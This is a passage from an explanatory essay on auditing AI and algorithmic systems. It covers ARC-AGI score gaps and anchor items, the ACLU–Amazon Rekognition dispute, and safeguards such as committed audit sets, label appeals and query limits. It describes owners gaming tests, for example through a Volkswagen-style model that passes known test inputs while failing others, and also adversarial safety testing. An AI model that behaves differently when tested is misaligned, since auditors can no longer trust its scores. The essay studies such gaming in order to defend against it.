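Detecting a three-point gap as clearly as the seven-point gap would take many more items, about 2,700 of each kind. The ARC-AGI-2 public and semi-private evaluation sets have only 120 puzzles each. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system whose developer tuned it on the public set. The system solved 76.11% of the public puzzles and 72.9% of the semi-private ones, and the paper presents this as a sign of limited overfitting. But the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points, so the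 result is also consistent with no true gap or with one as large as 14 points.

For the second version, ARC Prize accepts a score from an outside submission only if the public and semi-private results differ by at most three points. If puzzles were independent draws, a system equally good at both sets would exceed that limit more than half the time. ARC Prize has matched the average difficulty of the two sets to within one point, which helps, but one set may still be harder for a particular system.

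A small gap is also ambiguous, because the model may have memorized neither set or both. The Foundation watches for a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private items have leaked.

### Comparing scores from different versions

Once an auditor replaces the items, last year's score and this year's are no longer on the same scale. The best models scored about 80% on each of OpenAI's two coding tests before it dropped them, but that doesn't make the two scores equivalent. The ARC-AGI versions differ even more, because the third scores efficiency. A player that needs twice as many moves as the human benchmark gets a quarter of the credit for a level.

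Even the makers of a test can find it hard to tell which set is more difficult. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while the Foundation's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones, on which the Foundation expects higher scores. The policy may reflect results that came in after the paper.

Scores on two versions of a test can be compared if the versions share some items, called anchors. Makers of school and university entrance exams have long used this method. Suppose last year's audit set and this year's share 100 secret items and the rest differ. Last year's model got 75% of the anchors and 80% of the other items right, while this year's gets 85% of the anchors and 80% of the others. The anchors are the same in both years, so the new model is better by about ten points, and this year's other items must be about ten points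 harder. The new model's 80% therefore corresponds to roughly 90% on last year's other items. The ten-point gain is uncertain with only 100 anchors. If this year's model solved 15 anchors that last year's missed, and missed five that last year's solved, the standard error of the gain would be about 4.4 points. Using 400 anchors would halve it.

The adjustment fails if the anchors leak. An owner that had trained on them would also do ten points better on them, and the auditor would conclude that the rest of the test had become harder and raise the owner's score. Anchors are especially likely to leak because the auditor uses them more than once. The auditor should keep them in the best-protected set and replace some each year, so that consecutive versions share items but no item stays in use for long. LiveBench's monthly versions share about five-sixths of their questions, but those questions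 are public, so they make poor anchors.

Anchors also can't correct for changes in how the auditor runs the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9% in two runs on the same semi-private games. In the first run, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the second, it could also reuse its earlier reasoning through features OpenAI designed.

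An auditor can link versions without reusing any items by running the same published model, called a reference model, on both and taking the difference in its scores as the difference in difficulty. This works only if the reference model scores neither very low nor perfectly on the new version. In October 2026 the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the first ARC-AGI version, 78.1% on the second and 5.81% on the third. Because it solves so little of the third version, an auditor couldn't use it to tell whether a later set of games is slightly harder or much harder.

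## The dispute over the ACLU's test of Amazon Rekognition

Most of the safeguards described so far stop a model's owner from gaming a test, but an owner can also have good reason to complain about the auditor. In July 2018 Amazon accused the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organization, of testing its face recognition service on the wrong data with the wrong settings. The two sides had not agreed on any terms beforehand, so they argued about the test in public statements.

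### 28 members of Congress

Amazon sells the Rekognition service through its cloud business, AWS. A customer uploads photographs to build a database and then searches it for a face. Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score of up to 100% and reports only matches that score above a threshold, which is 80% unless the customer changes it.

In *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, Snow (2018) reports that the ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it for all 535 members of Congress, using Rekognition's default settings. Rekognition matched 28 of them with photographs of other people. The test cost $12.33. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, independently verified the results, according to BuzzFeed News.

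The software falsely matched 28 members, or 5% of Congress, but it compared each member's face with 25,000 photographs, making 13.4 million comparisons in total. If each of the 28 matched only one photograph, the software made one false match in about 480,000 comparisons. At the same rate, a database ten times as large would have produced false matches for about 220 members.

Of the 28 false matches, 11 (39%) were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Rekognition therefore falsely matched about 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the others. If race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid Case for Not Giving Its Face Recognition Tech* gives 39% as the error rate for non-white members, but it is their share of the errors.

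### Amazon's objections and the ACLU's replies

On the day the ACLU published its results, an Amazon spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that an 80% threshold was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people. The spokesperson said Amazon advised police to use at least 95%. A day later Matt Wood, then AWS's general manager for artificial intelligence, raised the recommended figure to 99% in a published reply. *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018) reprints extracts from the reply, in which he also says that police should treat a match as only one input among others.

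Wood also argued that an unrepresentative database can skew the results, that the arrest photographs may have done so, and that the ACLU had not disclosed its data or method. Amazon had searched for the members of Congress in a different collection of 850,000 faces, and the CCTV User Group quotes Wood's result of no false matches at a threshold of 99%.

The ACLU replied that Amazon never asks customers what they will use Rekognition for and gives them all the same default. Amazon's own website showed an 80% threshold in an example of using faces to match employees with their ID badges, which Singer (2018) also found in *Amazon’s Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says*. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*, a 2017 post by Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office on searching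 arrest photographs had used 85%. The ACLU also pointed out that Amazon's figure had gone from 80% to 95% to 99% within 48 hours.

In early 2019 reporters learned how the sheriff's office used the software. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that the system showed officers the five best candidates for each search, however low their scores, and that Amazon had helped design it. The ACLU's threshold was therefore stricter than the office's practice. An AWS executive first defended that practice on the grounds that people reviewed every lead. Amazon then published guidelines that again recommended a 99% threshold.

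The ACLU tested Rekognition with its default settings, while Amazon tested it at the 99% threshold it recommended. A higher threshold also rejects more genuine matches, and neither test measured how many Rekognition would miss at 99%. To measure that, a tester would have to put a second photograph of some of the lawmakers into the database.

Wood's complaint about the data does little to defend police use, since police do search arrest photographs, as Gizmodo pointed out, but it does bear on what caused the racial gap. Suppose the software only confuses people of the same race, and is equally likely to do so in every group. A group that supplies 40% of the arrest photographs would then have twice as many false matches per search as a group that supplies 20%. Those matches would still harm the people wrongly matched, but Amazon could not fix this part of the gap by making the software equally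 accurate for everyone. The ACLU's totals can't separate the effect of the photographs from that of the software.

### Later tests

The dispute resumed in January 2019, when *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported an audit of commercial products that included Rekognition. Amazon's software was worse than its rivals' at identifying the gender of women and of people with darker skin. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version, had not stated their confidence threshold, and had used a feature that guesses attributes such as gender instead of the one that matches faces. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology think tank ITIF, criticized news coverage for confusing the two features. POGO agrees that the features are distinct but argues that weakness in one makes weakness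 in the other likely.

AWS ran its own test on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in how accurately Rekognition classified their gender. It also searched for politicians in a set of a million faces and found no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold. AWS chose the data for both tests, so they need the same scrutiny as the ACLU's. NIST could not easily settle the dispute, because it tests software on its own computers and Rekognition runs only in Amazon's cloud. AWS said it would welcome working with NIST on a way to test it. According to MIT Technology Review, researchers answered Amazon's criticisms in an open letter that also asked the company to stop selling the software to police.

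In August 2019 the ACLU ran photographs of all 120 California state legislators against an arrest database. ACLU of Northern California's *Facial Recognition Technology Falsely Identifies 26 California Legislators with Mugshots* reports that the software falsely matched more than one in five, about four times the rate in the ACLU's earlier test of Congress. Amazon accused the ACLU of "knowingly misusing and misrepresenting" its software, according to Route Fifty's *Facial Recognition Software Incorrectly Flags 26 State Lawmakers as Criminals, ACLU Says* (2019). An ACLU lawyer told Gizmodo that the two tests were not directly comparable because the images, and perhaps the algorithms, were different.

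The consumer website Comparitech repeated the Congress test in 2020 with four random sets of 25,000 arrest photographs. At a confidence threshold of 80%, Rekognition falsely matched an average of 32 of 530 American politicians, or 6%. At 95%, there were no false matches. This supports Amazon's claim that the threshold caused the ACLU's false matches. The 80% result also suggests that the ACLU had not picked an unusually damaging set of photographs, although Amazon may have changed the software between the two tests.

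Comparitech published every match that scored at least 70%, along with its score, so readers can recount the results at any higher threshold. If the ACLU had done the same in 2018, Amazon and its critics could have argued about which threshold to use while working from the same data.

### The owner's possible complaints

Amazon objected to the data and settings used in the 2018 test. A model's owner could have other complaints about a test, and each needs a different safeguard.

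| Complaint | How it could arise in a test like the ACLU's | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative items | The photographs differ from those that police search | An agreed description of the population |
| Unsuitable settings | The tester uses 80% when the owner recommends 99% | A metric and settings fixed in advance |
| Items chosen to make this model fail | The tester tries many sets of photographs and publishes the worst result | The auditor commits to the audit set before any contact with the model |
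| Wrong labels | A lawmaker really is in the arrest photographs | An appeal on labels |
| Queries meant to reconstruct the model | The tester uses the answers to train a copy | A limit on queries |

A description of the population should be specific enough for an outsider to check whether an item belongs. For a police search, it might state which county's arrest photographs are in the database, how old they are, and whether the faces police search for come from official portraits or security cameras. In R²esPIR, the owner and the auditor agree on the whole pool of items instead of a description, but then the owner sees every item.

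The parties have to agree on the software version, the threshold and the size of the database, as well as whether to measure accuracy or false matches. If the owner's default settings differ from the ones it recommends, the auditor should test both, because some customers will never read the recommendation. The owner should also commit to its recommendation before the test. Otherwise it could revise the recommendation after a bad result and say that the auditor used the wrong settings.

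The commitment protects the owner from an auditor who picks out errors and presents them as a representative sample. Suppose a bank's model makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 applications. An auditor who has already seen all the model's answers could pick 1,000 applications that include every mistake and report an error rate of 50%. If the auditor had to choose the 1,000 before sending any of them, they could not select for mistakes, and a random choice would give a rate close to 5%.

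This safeguard is hard to enforce for a public service such as Rekognition. A time-stamped hash shows when the auditor fixed the audit set, but the auditor may have already tried the items from another account. One remedy is to draw the set randomly from a committed pool, using a public or jointly made seed, so that the auditor doesn't choose the items. Another is to commit to the set before the owner releases a new version and then test that version, though it may still have many of the old version's weaknesses.

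Appeals over labels work best if the owner can see the disputed items after the test and an outside expert rules on them without knowing which answer was the model's. The owner will contest only the labels that lower the model's score. Suppose 30 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong, and the model's true accuracy is 70%. On about 21 of the 30, the model will be right but marked wrong, and on the other nine it will be wrong but marked right. If the owner wins all 21 appeals, the model's score will be 70.9% instead of 70%. To remove this bias, the expert can also recheck a random sample of the items marked right. When the test items must stay secret from the owner, the expert has to do all the checking.

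A limit on queries matters most when the answers are detailed. If a credit model multiplies ten facts about an applicant by fixed weights, adds a constant and returns the exact score, anyone could work out all 11 hidden numbers from 11 well-chosen applications. If the model returned only "approve" or "decline", each answer would reveal at most one bit of information. An auditor can therefore agree to receive only decisions, or only the total score, and to stop after a fixed number of queries. The limit should be at least the sample size the test needs, or the model's owner could use it to avoid a meaningful audit.

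### A test written without sight of the model

*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) considers these problems from both the buyer's and the seller's side. "Lemons" is economists' word for bad goods that buyers can't tell from good ones. The paper's main example is Volkswagen, which designed diesel engines to run differently during emissions tests than on the road. Regulators had the cars and could have discovered this by changing their test, but Volkswagen knew which conditions they would check.

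The paper proves that for any finite test of a task with infinitely many possible inputs, there is a model that gets every test input right and every other input wrong. The model in the proof is much like the bank's lookup table in the first section.

A buyer with access to the model has the opposite temptation. If the price depends on the score, the buyer can write a test that this model will do badly on. The buyer can also copy the model without paying. Buchsbaum and colleagues propose secure computation to prevent cheating by either side. It hides the model from the buyer and the test from the seller, so the seller can't fit the model to the test. They conclude that such a test is fair in the sense that the buyer can't tailor it to fail a specific offer.

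They acknowledge that the buyer can still write a hard test, and they leave how to encourage or measure honest tests to later work. If several sellers compete on the same hard test, their ranking may still be useful even though all the scores are low. A single seller who has to reach a fixed pass mark has no such comparison, but could ask the buyer to run a public reference model on the test to see whether it is harder than ordinary data.

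The argument also depends on the buyer knowing nothing else about the model. A buyer who has used the seller's public service, or who knows that the model's training data contained few elderly people, could fill the test with elderly people, and secure computation would hide this choice as well as it hides an honest one.

To show that the method was practical, the team tested a loan model of 32 small decision trees on a customer's 48 attributes. Three servers shared the calculation, which took 15.4 seconds and stayed secure even if one of them cheated.

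Sellers can still learn about a hidden test from their scores, as developers can at NIST. The paper proposes adding random noise to each score and releasing only a pass or a fail. In theory, *n* test items can then serve for roughly *n*² models, even if each seller adjusts its next model after every verdict. But by the paper's worst-case formulas, an auditor would need about six million items to keep the risk of any wrong verdict to 10%, even while accepting uncertain verdicts within ten points of the pass mark. Smaller tests may remain reliable for a while in practice, but without the guarantee.

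### Opening a random part of the pool

The simplest way to let owners check a hidden test for unfairness is to show them part of it. The auditor commits to a pool of, say, 1,100 items, and the owner commits to its model. They then use a public or jointly made seed to pick 100 items for the owner to inspect, and the auditor tests the model on the other 1,000. Because the model is already fixed, the owner can't train it on the items it inspected before the test.

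By the same arithmetic as in TRUCE, opening 100 items finds at least one bad one with a probability of 99.4% if 5% of the pool is bad. Rarer faults take more items to find:

| Items opened | Chance of finding one if 5% are bad | If 2% are bad | If 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 33% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 87% | 63% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 95% |

If none of the 100 items checked is bad, the owner can be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of the pool is bad. Even if the model failed on all the bad items, its score would drop by about three points, and the parties can allow for this when they set the pass mark.

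They also need to decide beforehand how many bad items should stop the test, since even a good pool usually contains a few. If they open 100 items and tolerate two bad ones, a pool with 1% bad items would pass 92% of the time, but a pool with 5% would still pass 12% of the time. Opening 300 and tolerating seven is better for both sides, because the 1% pool would pass about 99% of the time and the 5% pool less than 2%.

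The owner should check each opened item against the agreed description of the population, and then check whether the mix of items matches it too. The ACLU's database could have been skewed, as Wood suspected, even if every photograph in it was a genuine arrest photograph. If 30% of the photographs were supposed to show Black people and 50 of the 100 opened ones did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But finding 35 would be quite ordinary, so inspecting 100 items can reveal only a large skew.

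Inspection is also poor at detecting items that are valid but unusually hard. A loan application from someone with a thin credit history looks the same whether it was drawn at random or chosen by an auditor who wanted the model to fail. The owner also has to recognize bad items, which can be difficult even for experts, as the errors in FrontierMath show.

### When hostile items are the purpose

An auditor should sometimes look for test items that make the model fail. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, a random sample of 1,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of including a case. People who want to abuse a model don't choose their requests at random, so a safety audit needs testers who search for weaknesses as an attacker would. Volkswagen's regulators could have learned more from a few drives under conditions the company did not expect than from repeating the standard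 test.

In this kind of test, the auditor has to see the model's answers before choosing the next item, so committing to the items in advance would defeat the purpose. The owner's protection comes from how the auditor reports the result. If an auditor tries 5,000 requests and finds 40 that get harmful answers, the report should give both numbers, explain how the auditor searched and what access it had, and say that it chose the items to cause failures. The report should not present 40 out of 5,000, or 40 out of the 50 worst, as the error rate that customers can expect. To publish an error rate as well, the auditor should measure it separately on a random sample.

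The owner should receive the 40 requests so that it can reproduce and fix the failures. It may fix only those 40, so the auditor needs to search again for others before reporting that the problem is gone.

The ACLU searched for every member of Congress instead of picking the ones most likely to produce an error, and it said it had used the default settings, so its test was not adversarial in this sense. It did choose well-known people whose misidentification would attract attention, but that doesn't make the software more likely to fail on them. The 28 false matches are good evidence that Rekognition could misidentify people at Amazon's default settings, but much weaker evidence of how often it would do so at a 99% confidence threshold or with photographs from a security camera.
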